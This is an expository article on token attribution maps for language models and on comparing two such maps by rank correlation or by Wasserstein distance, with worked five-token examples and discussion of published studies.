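# Comparing token attribution maps with rank correlation and Wasserstein distance

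## What token attribution maps are and how two of them are compared

A token attribution map is a list of scores, one for each token (a piece of the input text), that estimates how much each token influenced a language model's output. Researchers use these maps to debug predictions, look for bias, and test theories about which parts of a long text affect the output most. The many methods for computing these maps often give different results, and there is usually no known correct map to check against, so researchers tend to test a map by measuring how well it agrees with one from another method. They can measure agreement with rank correlation, which compares the order of the tokens when ranked by score, or with Wasserstein distance, which compares where the influence lies along the text.

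### The parts of a language model that matter here

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", it should give "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. The model actually works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token is often a whole word, but one twelve-word German title in the book splits into 27 tokens.

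The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Everything after that is arithmetic on vectors, so it makes sense to ask how the output would change if a token's embedding changed slightly.

Most current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in an earlier draft of the same book). Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. In simplified form, it replaces the vector at each position with a weighted sum of vectors, using positive weights that sum to 1. A causal mask limits the sum to vectors at that position and earlier ones. A residual connection adds each layer's input back to its output, which also carries each token's own vector directly through the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at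 the last position into a raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

### Maps from gradients and from deletion

To build a map, a researcher first picks one number f to explain, such as the logit or the probability of the predicted token. Write e_j for the embedding of token j. The simplest map is the gradient norm:

g_j = ‖∂f/∂e_j‖

This is the size of the change in f per small change in the token's embedding, or gradient influence for short. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) interpret the norm geometrically as the largest shift in the chosen output that any nudge of a fixed tiny size to the embedding could produce. A single backward pass yields the scores for all tokens. Liu and colleagues build three maps by choosing f to explain the logit of one target word, the shape of the whole predicted distribution,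 or the model's confidence.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself:

a_j = e_j · ∂f/∂e_j

The product a_j can be negative. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes it as a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the slope at the actual input in a straight line to estimate the effect of a larger change. If that change is shrinking the token's embedding to zero, a_j estimates how much f would fall if the token were removed. The gradient norm instead measures how sensitive f is to a small change in the embedding, in the direction that changes f most.

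Integrated gradients take the slope at many points instead of one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from a baseline input e′ to the actual input e and accumulate the gradients along it:

IG_j = (e_j − e′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂e_j dα

In practice, a sum over tens or hundreds of points approximates the integral. With a zero baseline and a single point, the input itself, the formula reduces to gradient times input. The method satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores add up exactly to f(e) − f(e′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero vector as the baseline for text, but this choice is debatable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary left-to-right models never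 learned to treat a zero embedding as missing information, so a zero baseline puts them in a state that training did not cover.

The same worry applies to blank-out, which needs no gradients at all. It sets one embedding to zero, runs the model again, and records how far the output moved:

b_j = |f(x) − f(x with e_j = 0)|

*A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) uses this form, taking f as the logit of the token that the model originally predicted and leaving all positions and the mask unchanged. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses an older version, which replaces the token with a placeholder for an unknown word and scores it by the effect on the probability of the correct class. Others call these methods occlusion or ablation. They require one extra run of the model per token, so long texts need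 many runs.

### Maps from attention

Attention rollout, also from Abnar and Zuidema, treats each attention weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. The share that travels along a path through several layers is the product of the weights on that path, and the total share from an input token to the output is the sum over all paths between them. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices computes these totals.

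Let W_t be the attention matrix of layer t, averaged over the parallel attention heads in the layer, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves every token where it is. Then

M_t = (1 − λ_t) I + λ_t W_t

P = M_T ⋯ M_2 M_1

and the last row of P is the map for the next-token prediction. The number λ_t sets how much of the signal comes through attention and how much through the residual connection. Setting λ_t = 1 leaves the residual connection out. Abnar and Zuidema set it to 1/2 in every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues measure it in each layer of the actual model, from the relative size of the two contributions.

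The residual term can change which token gets the most weight, even in a tiny case. With three tokens, two layers, and attention spread evenly over the tokens the causal mask allows, the rows of each attention matrix are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Without the residual term, the last row of the product is about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11), so most of the weight is on the first token. That token contributes directly and also through the second and third tokens, which already contain some of it after the first layer. With λ = 1/2, the last row is about (0.32, 0.24, 0.44), so the third token has the most weight and the second has the least.

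In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the rollout weight on the first token tends to 1 as the number of layers grows in a causal model without residual connections, whatever the text. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that rollout on a masked model would lean towards the initial tokens, though their own experiments used a model with no causal mask.

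Rollout uses only the network's attention weights and never involves f, so it gives the same map whichever next token the researcher wants to explain. Using only these weights takes little compute. Because the map doesn't depend on the output, researchers usually want to check it against one that does.

### From raw scores to an influence profile

These maps come in different units. Gradient norms are rates of change, blank-out scores are differences in a logit, and rollout weights are shares that already sum to 1. To put them on the same footing, a researcher drops the signs and divides by the total:

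p_j = |s_j| / Σ_k |s_k|

where s_j is the raw score of token j. The result is an influence profile, a probability distribution over token positions.

This step throws information away. The raw scores (3, −1, 1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) both become the profile (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). In the first map the second token worked against the output, and the scores were ten times larger in the case of the first token. Neither fact survives. Completeness goes too, since the new scores add up to 1 regardless of what the model did. (Cutting negative scores to zero instead of dropping their signs would give yet another profile, (0.75, 0, 0.25).)

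The signs can matter a great deal. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to explain a model's preference for a good answer over a bad one, adding up each token's scores across the dimensions of its embedding to get one signed number. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially raised the preference for the good answer, while removing those with the most positive scores lowered it. An influence profile would show both groups only as influential. Converting a gradient norm to an influence profile loses less information, because a norm has no sign, but it still discards the norm's overall size.

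### One text or a whole corpus

A map for a single text scores the particular words in that text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, using inputs like "the key to the cabinets", and compared maps on 2,000 test sentences. In this example, it matters whether "key" or "cabinets" gets the higher score.

Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory concerns position, for instance whether tokens at the start and end of a long text have more influence than those in the middle. They computed gradient norms on many texts of equal length (1,000 samples of 2,048 tokens in the first version of the paper), averaged the raw scores at each position, and then normalised the averages. Because the word at a given position varies from text to text, averaging mostly removes the effect of the words and leaves the effect of position. A good match between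 two methods' corpus profiles therefore gives little reason to trust either method on a single sentence.

The order of those two steps matters. Suppose two texts of two tokens each have raw scores (8, 2) and (0.1, 0.9). Averaging first gives the profile (0.74, 0.26), because the text with large scores dominates. Normalising each text first and then averaging gives (0.45, 0.55), so the second token now scores higher. The choice of f can also change how much each text counts. On a single text, the gradients of a token's probability and log probability differ only by a factor common to all positions, so they yield the same profile. Over a corpus, they yield different profiles because that factor varies from text to text.

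### Why researchers compare maps with one another

In a linear model there is little to argue about. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, then gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give each input its weight times its value, and blank-out gives the size of the same number. (The gradient norm already differs, since it gives the size of the weight alone.)

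Attribution methods can disagree when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with zero as the baseline. Integrated gradients and the gradient norm both assign all the credit to x₁, the input that limits the output. But setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so blank-out scores them equally and the profile is (0.5, 0.5). None of these results is a mistake, because the methods measure different things, and the question "how much did this input matter?" is too vague to determine which method to use.

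Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise the point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods. They argue that every method they cover depends on choices such as what counts as the absence of an input and which baseline to use, and that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed until someone states those choices.

Checking a map against the model's behaviour is also difficult. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to devise empirical tests, but found none that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. Human judgement does not settle whether a map is faithful either. A person may be sure that "key" should decide the verb, but a model can get the right answer from other tokens, and a faithful map would then have to show those tokens.

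Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes list agreement across methods as one way to validate an attribution, since high agreement increases confidence. Usually one of the two maps is the prediction, for example a rollout computed from a theory, and the other is the reference, most often a gradient profile. The reference is also an estimate. Herasimchyk and colleagues call their gradient profile a proxy for influence, and they repeat the comparison with blank-out to check whether the result depends on the gradient profile.

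A text of five tokens is enough to show what such a comparison involves. R is the reference profile, and the other four are candidate predictions:

| Profile | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
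| F | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A puts the tokens in the right order: the fifth first, then the first, fourth, third and second. But it is nearly flat, and it gives the fifth token less than half of the influence that R does. B gives the fifth token almost the right amount and is never off by more than 0.10, but it swaps the positions of the first and second tokens, ranking the second token second and the first token last. C puts all the influence on the first token, as rollout without the residual term does in a very deep model. F is the map someone would write down if they knew nothing about the model.

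Whether A or B better predicts R depends on what a prediction is supposed to get right, and researchers disagree about which score to use and what a good score would prove. A prediction that is close to a gradient profile might correctly describe how the model works, or the two calculations might produce similar lists for some other reason.

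## The case for comparing the order of tokens: Spearman and Kendall correlation

Researchers who favour rank correlation would choose A, because it puts all five tokens in the right order. They argue that people use attribution maps to find out which tokens mattered most, and that the sizes of the scores depend too much on arithmetic choices to be worth matching.

Suppose one researcher reports the gradient norm of each token and another reports its square. They have measured the same thing, but if the first researcher gets profile R, the second gets a profile that gives the fifth token 0.77 instead of 0.50. Scaling both maps to sum to 1 doesn't remove this discrepancy, because it only removes a difference in units. Squaring the scores, or applying any other function that keeps larger scores larger, doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the rank correlation between the two maps is exactly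 1.

Many people who use attribution maps at work seem to compare them by the order of the features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about what counts as a disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. LIME, for example, reports the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted around the input, while SHAP divides the predicted probability among the features. Most of the interviewees looked instead at which features ranked highest (21 of 25), whether the signs matched (19), how the top features were ordered (18), and which of two particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision, ranked higher (16).

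The interviews support comparing order, but mainly among the top five to ten features, which is as far down as people usually looked. The interviewees' examples also came from loan decisions, where features have names but no position in a sequence, so the interviews are weaker evidence about how to test a theory of position.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) made a more recent argument for ranks in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, a study of language models. For each question, they sampled five explanations that the model gave after answering, and compared the map for the answer with the map for each explanation. They scored each comparison by Spearman correlation and by cosine similarity, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of commonsense questions, with maps from LIME, cosine similarity averaged 0.08 for the worst of the five explanations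 and 0.09 for the best, while Spearman correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst and 0.32 for the best. Admoni and colleagues concluded that Spearman correlation separates good explanations from bad ones more clearly, and they used it to choose training data.

I would not put much weight on that gap, because "best" and "worst" here mean highest and lowest on the measure itself, and a noisier measure would also produce a wide gap. The ranking does make sense in one reported example. The model answered "windy", and the explanation that focused on wind filling the sails scored 0.25, while one that focused on calm seas scored 0.08.

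### The formulas and the treatment of ties

Both scores start from ranks. The token with the highest score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. If there are n tokens and d_j is the difference between token j's ranks in the two maps, Spearman's rho is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_j d_j² / (n(n² − 1))

It equals 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, describe it more simply as the Pearson correlation of the ranks. (Pearson correlation measures how close two lists of numbers come to a straight-line relationship.)

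Kendall's tau uses pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if both maps rank the same token higher, and discordant if they rank different tokens higher. With N_c concordant and N_d discordant pairs,

τ = (N_c − N_d) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A τ of 0.5 therefore means that the maps agree on three pairs out of four.

The first two tokens swap second and fifth place between R and B, so each moves three places, and the other ranks match. Spearman's ρ is therefore 1 − 6 × 18/120 = 0.10. Five of the ten token pairs are concordant and five are discordant, so Kendall's τ is 0.

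These formulas assume that no two tokens in a map have the same score, but C has four tokens at zero. The usual treatment gives each of them the average of the ranks they occupy, here 3.5, and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which is 0.35. The shortcut formula for ρ is not valid when there are ties. It would give 0.50 for C and for any completely flat map, whatever the reference. The Pearson correlation is undefined for a flat map like F, because it divides by the spread of the ranks, which is zero.

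For Kendall's tau there are two common corrections. Dividing by the total number of pairs, ties included, gives τ_a. The other version, τ_b, allows for the information lost to ties:

τ_b = (N_c − N_d) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where N = n(n − 1)/2 and T₁ and T₂ count the tied pairs in each map. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that Kendall meant τ_a for measuring the accuracy of one ranking against a reference, and τ_b for measuring agreement between two rankings when neither is the reference. By that rule τ_a suits a predicted profile better, though software often reports τ_b. C scores 0.20 by τ_a and 0.32 by τ_b.

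Breaking ties arbitrarily is much worse than either. ρ is −0.40 if a program lists C's four tied tokens from left to right, and 0.90 if it lists them from right to left. Corsi and Urbano found a related problem in comparisons of search engines, where breaking ties by document number inflated the similarity because tied documents appeared in the same order in both lists. Two token maps with many exact zeros would have the same problem if a program broke ties by position.

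### What rank scores reward

Here are the candidate profiles scored against R, with Pearson correlation and cosine similarity of the raw values for comparison:

| Profile | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ_b | Pearson | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| F | none | none | none | 0.78 |

One reason to compare ranks is that cosine similarity can be high even when a map carries no information about the text. F is such a map, yet it scores 0.78 in the cosine column because any two lists of positive numbers point in roughly similar directions. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights in an image model with gradient-based importance on 10,000 test images. For most images, Kendall's tau was about 0.05 and cosine similarity was above 0.7.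 Someone who saw only the cosine figures might think that the maps agreed well.

A's perfect score is harder to defend because the profile is nearly flat. Moving 5% of A's influence between tokens would turn it into F, which has no rank score. Moving another 5% in the same direction would reverse the order and bring ρ to −1. A researcher who saw only ρ = 1.00 could not tell that the prediction was this fragile.

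Turning B into R requires moving only 12% of its influence, but B's first four tokens all have between 0.10 and 0.14, and the order within that narrow range decides most of its rank score. Turning C into R requires moving 80% of its influence, and C gives nothing to the token that has half of the influence in R, yet C scores higher than B on both rank correlations. These are extreme cases because there are only five tokens, but I think they fairly show that a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that a prediction gives each token the right amount of influence.

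Rank correlation also does not depend on where tokens are in the text, so shuffling the columns of the table of profiles leaves every score above unchanged. B moves some influence from the first token to its neighbour, and its score would be no lower if that influence had moved two thousand tokens away. This invariance is desirable when the items are documents or loan features, and Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, calls it a trivial requirement for a correlation measure. It is less clearly desirable when the theory under test is about position.

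### Why long texts are a problem

In a long text, most tokens usually have little influence, so most pairs of tokens consist of two such tokens. For example, a text of 2,048 tokens in which 102 (5%) matter has about 2.1 million pairs, and in 90% of them neither token matters. If a prediction ranked all 102 important tokens perfectly and put the rest in random order, it would score a τ of 0.10 and a ρ of 0.14 on average. Most people would take scores that low to mean that the prediction had failed, even for the important tokens.

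Vigna found the same effect in measures of how important a Wikipedia page is. Ranking pages by number of incoming links and by PageRank, which also depends on where the links come from, gave nearly the same top 20. But Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.75 over all of the about four million pages, and 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links. The overall tau was lowered by the large number of pages at the bottom, whose order was mostly noise.

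Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) use a seven-word film review to argue against rank correlation in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*. One attribution map gives "great" a score of 1.00, and the other gives it 0.80. Both maps score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06 but rank them in opposite orders. Kendall's tau between the maps is −0.43, while Pearson correlation is 0.99. Earlier studies of attribution for text, including Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and a study by Neely and colleagues, had relied on Kendall's tau. Jukić and colleagues recommend replacing it with Pearson correlation.

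Their measurements are less convincing than their toy example. They compared four attribution methods on two models and four datasets, and Pearson correlation was higher than Kendall's tau wherever the maps weren't identical. For example, on film reviews with the small transformer DistilBERT, integrated gradients and a related method had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 and a tau of 0.29. They took this as a sign that tau penalizes trivial differences too heavily. But tau is usually smaller even without a noisy tail. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.55 would correspond to a tau of about 0.37. Attribution scores aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the different scales of the two coefficients.

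Pearson correlation also has a weakness, because a single large score can determine it. If both maps put most of their weight on the first token of a text, the correlation will be close to 1 even if they disagree about the other tokens. Someone interested in those other tokens would have good reason to use ranks instead.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how noisy the order of tokens is in practice. It used ten variants of DistilBERT, each made by adding small random numbers to the attention weights, and ranked the tokens of test sentences in each variant. The mean Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.64. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed order in more than a tenth of the cases. The experiment probably overstates the usual instability, because the added noise was large compared with the changes from fine-tuning, for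 which the figure was 14.5%. Changing the weights may also change which tokens the model depends on, so some of the reordering may not be noise.

Averaging over many texts, as Herasimchyk and colleagues do, makes the order of positions more stable. A small but consistent difference between two positions in the middle may then be real. It still counts as much towards τ as a large difference between the middle and the end. (Neighbouring positions also tend to have similar influence, which affects how impressive a high score is.)

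### Giving the top of the list more weight

The simplest remedy is to compare only the k highest-scoring tokens and report the fraction that the two maps share. A and R share their top two tokens, so their overlap at k = 2 is 1. B and R share one of their top two, so their overlap is 0.5.

The result depends on k. B's overlap with R is 1 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2, 0.67 at k = 3, and necessarily 1 at k = 5, which includes every token. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, studied this with six attribution methods on sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens. Agreement generally rose as k approached the length of the text, and the effect of k differed between methods. They suggest setting k separately for each map to its number of peaks, meaning tokens that score above both neighbours and above the map's mean. This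 gave about 4.5 tokens per text for one version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators highlighted about 4. Agreement for gradient times input was 0.10 higher than with k fixed at 1, but only 0.01 higher than with k fixed at 5, so much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding a k that is too small.

The ordinary formulas also don't apply when two top-k lists contain different tokens. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) defines distances for such lists. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) uses a simple version, which gives any feature missing from one list the rank k + 1 and then computes Kendall's tau.

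Rank-biased overlap avoids choosing a single k. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for comparing things like search results. It computes the overlap A_d of the top d items at every depth d and takes a weighted average:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) A_d

The number p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the top of the rankings. With p = 0.5, B scores 0.82 against R, if we treat the lists as identical below fifth place. RBO runs from 0 to 1, and 0 means that the lists share no tokens. Two complete rankings of the same tokens share all of them, so even a reversed ranking scores above 0. An RBO of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a Spearman correlation of 0.5.

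Vigna's weighted Kendall correlation also ranges from −1 to 1, but it weights each pair of items in proportion to 1/r_i + 1/r_j, where r_i and r_j are their ranks. Since the two maps may rank the items differently, Vigna computes the score once with each map's ranks and averages the results. B's score rises from 0.00 to 0.28 because the maps agree on every pair that includes the fifth token. In the Wikipedia example, the correlation between incoming links and PageRank rises from 0.75 to 0.95, which fits the near-identical top 20 much better.

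But the result depends on the choice of weights. When Vigna made them fall more slowly, with the logarithm of the rank, the Wikipedia figure was 0.76, hardly different from the unweighted one. When they fell with the square of the rank, it was 1.00. A researcher who tries several weightings and reports one could get almost any answer in between, so it seems important to fix the weighting, as well as k and p, before looking at the results.

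Another option is to rank larger units. *XU-RS* (2026) adds up the token scores within the question and within each answer option, then ranks these sections to check whether repeated attribution runs on a Llama model agree. It requires a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 between section rankings, a mean overlap of at least 0.75 among the top 20 tokens, and a median difference of at most 0.02 between the sections' shares of the total. Only the last of these criteria compares the sizes of the attributions.

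Papers now commonly report several measures side by side. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares methods for scoring training examples instead of input tokens, reports Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and rank-biased overlap. Measures of overlap and measures of order can give opposite results. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared the three features that different language models named as most important to a decision. The models' choices overlapped more on a task about monitoring prompts than on one about recommending advisors (0.73 against 0.68), but the models agreed less on the order of the features they shared (0.78 against 0.87).

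Tokens can be ranked by the absolute or signed value of their scores, and the choice can change the correlation. Ranking by absolute value treats a token that strongly opposed the output as important, while ranking by signed value puts it last. For the raw scores (3, −2, 1) and (3, 2, 1), ρ is 1 by absolute value but 0.5 by signed value. Schwarzschild and colleagues, who rank by absolute value, show a pair of maps with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. Influence profiles contain no negative numbers, so both rankings are the same.

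### Krishna and colleagues' six measures

Krishna and colleagues turned what they heard in the interviews into six agreement scores. The last column applies them to B and R, with k = 3 where a score needs a k:

| Measure | What it counts | B and R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both maps include | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank | 0.67 |
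| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ over a chosen set of features | 0.10 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs from a chosen set in the same order | 0.50 |

Rank agreement is strict. If one feature moves from last place to first, every other feature moves down by one and the score drops to 0, even though most pairs are still in the same order. Without ties, pairwise rank agreement is Kendall's tau rescaled to (1 + τ)/2, so unrelated rankings score about 0.5.

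They applied these scores to LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other scores. I don't think that means much, because the dataset has seven features and they used k = 5. Any two top-five lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Rank correlation varied widely, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants.

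Among the gradient methods, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. The two pairs agreed poorly with each other. This is to be expected, because only the second pair estimates the effect of removing an input.

Agreement was worse on text. The text model was a news classifier that used an LSTM, an older kind of network. With k = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, and feature agreement between the plain gradient and gradient times input was 0.61. LIME's rank correlation with other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6, and SHAP's was about 0.2 to 0.4. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features, which is consistent with the arithmetic for long texts.

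On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were image segments, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels. The methods also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feature size on agreement.

They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 people from universities and companies. In cases of disagreement, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. Participants often gave general reasons, such as a method's theory or how recent it was, or said that one explanation fitted their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and about a third described no way of resolving them.

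### An early test of attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's 2020 experiment is an early example of using rank correlation to test maps built from attention. On their singular-or-plural task, they compared three such maps with blank-out scores and with gradients. The maps were raw attention in a given layer, rollout with the residual term, and attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow from an input token to the output.

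The mean Spearman correlations for the last of the model's six layers, with the spread across the test sentences, were:

| Map | With blank-out | With gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 0.29 ± 0.39 | 0.46 ± 0.35 |
| Rollout | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.54 ± 0.31 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 ± 0.22 | 0.61 ± 0.28 |

Abnar and Zuidema concluded that rollout and flow approximate the influence of input tokens better than raw attention does. Their last-layer results support this on average, but the spread is large enough that the correlation must have been weak on many individual sentences. Rollout's lead over raw attention also depends on the choice of reference, at 0.42 with blank-out but only 0.08 with gradients.

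Raw attention in the first layer, however, had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out and 0.53 with gradients, almost the same as rollout through all six layers. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer rollout to the first layer's raw attention. This makes sense because the vectors entering the first layer haven't yet mixed information from different tokens.

The results didn't carry over well to a second model. On 100 sentences, using a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, each with a spread of about 0.2. Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout and flow as slightly better, but with so few sentences, differences of 0.04 or 0.05 are weak evidence.

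They also noticed that rollout concentrates its weight on fewer tokens, while flow spreads it across a group of important ones. Their rank correlations with blank-out are nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.70. Finding out which method has the concentration right would require a score that depends on how much influence each token gets.

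## The case for comparing where influence lies: Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance depends on how much influence each token gets and where it is in the text. Researchers who favour it think of influence as an amount spread along a line. If a prediction puts some of that influence one token too far to the right, they count it as a small error, but putting it at the other end of the text is a large one.

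Suppose the reference profile for a text of 2,048 tokens gives all the influence to token 500. One prediction gives it all to token 501, and another to token 2,000. Both have a Spearman correlation of about −0.0005 with the reference, which is what unrelated maps would get, but their Wasserstein distances from the reference are 0.0005 and 0.73. The first prediction is almost perfect for someone who wants to know which part of a long text affects the output, and only the Wasserstein distance shows this.

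### Optimal transport on a line

Optimal transport compares two distributions "by asking how mass should move", as Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, puts it. Let p be the predicted profile and q the reference profile. A transport plan lists the amount f_ij ≥ 0 that moves from token i to token j. All of the influence at token i has to go somewhere (it may stay put), so Σ_j f_ij = p_i. Each token also has to end up with the right amount, so Σ_i f_ij = q_j. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

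W(p, q) = min over f of Σ_ij f_ij d_ij

Here d_ij is the ground metric, the distance a unit of influence moves from token i to token j. For W1 on a text of n tokens, scaled to length 1, this distance is |i − j|/(n − 1). Moving all the influence from the first token to the last gives W1 = 1, and moving it all to a neighbouring token gives W1 = 1/(n − 1).

Finding the optimal plan usually means solving an optimisation problem with n² unknowns. On a line the problem is simpler, because the optimal plan never needs to change the order of the influence it moves. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves this using cumulative distributions, which give the total influence up to each position.

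Let P_k and Q_k be the totals over the first k tokens in the two profiles, and consider the boundary between token k and token k + 1. If P_k is larger than Q_k, at least the excess has to cross this boundary to the right. If it is smaller, at least the shortfall has to cross to the left. The order-preserving plan moves exactly that much across every boundary, and each crossing costs 1/(n − 1). Therefore

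W1(p, q) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_k |P_k − Q_k|

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. A computer can work this out in a single pass through the text.

### Scores for the five-token profiles

The cumulative totals of R are 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 1.00, and the totals of A are 0.22, 0.39, 0.57, 0.77 and 1.00. The gaps at the four boundaries between tokens are 0.02, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.27, which add up to 0.65. With five tokens the spacing is 1/4, so W1 is 0.65 × 1/4 = 0.1625.

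The plan with the least movement gives the same total. In A, the first four tokens each have too much influence and the fifth has too little, so 0.02 has to move four places, 0.12 three, 0.08 two and 0.05 one. The total is 0.08 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.65, with distance measured in tokens.

Here are the gaps for all the candidates, with the Spearman correlations for comparison:

| Profile | Gap after token 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Sum | W1 | Spearman's ρ |
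| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.1625 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.0325 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 2.70 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| F | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.175 | none |

The two scores put A and B in opposite orders. A has a perfect rank correlation, but its W1 distance from R is five times B's and only slightly smaller than that of the flat profile F. Most of B's error comes from placing 0.09 of the influence on the second token instead of the first, which changes the ranks a lot but adds little to W1. C has a higher rank correlation than B but is by far the worst by W1.

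Unlike rank correlation, W1 changes if a researcher squares the gradient norms. The squared version of R is 0.163 from R, the same distance as A. A W1 score therefore only makes sense if there is a reason to choose this scale of influence over others, such as a theory that predicts shares of gradient norm.

Researchers who predict where people look in pictures have had the same problem. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) argues that different scores favour differently shaped maps even when the maps contain the same information. It proposes that each model supply one probability distribution, and derives the best map for each score from that distribution. There is no equally obvious way to do this for token attribution, because a gradient norm doesn't estimate a probability.

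### Two facts that help in reading a score

W1 is the average distance a unit of influence has to travel. Multiplying it by n − 1 converts it into tokens, which are often easier to picture. On a text of 2,048 tokens, a W1 of only 0.01 means an average move of about 20 tokens.

If one profile has everything on the first token, its distance from any other profile equals the other profile's mean position. There is only one possible plan in this case, since every unit starts at position 0 and has to travel to its destination. With the five positions at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the mean position of R is

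0.05 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.675

which is the W1 of C. It is also the worst score that any prediction of R can get, because no profile is further from a reference than one with everything at the end opposite to most of the influence. A score of 0.675 is therefore worse than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

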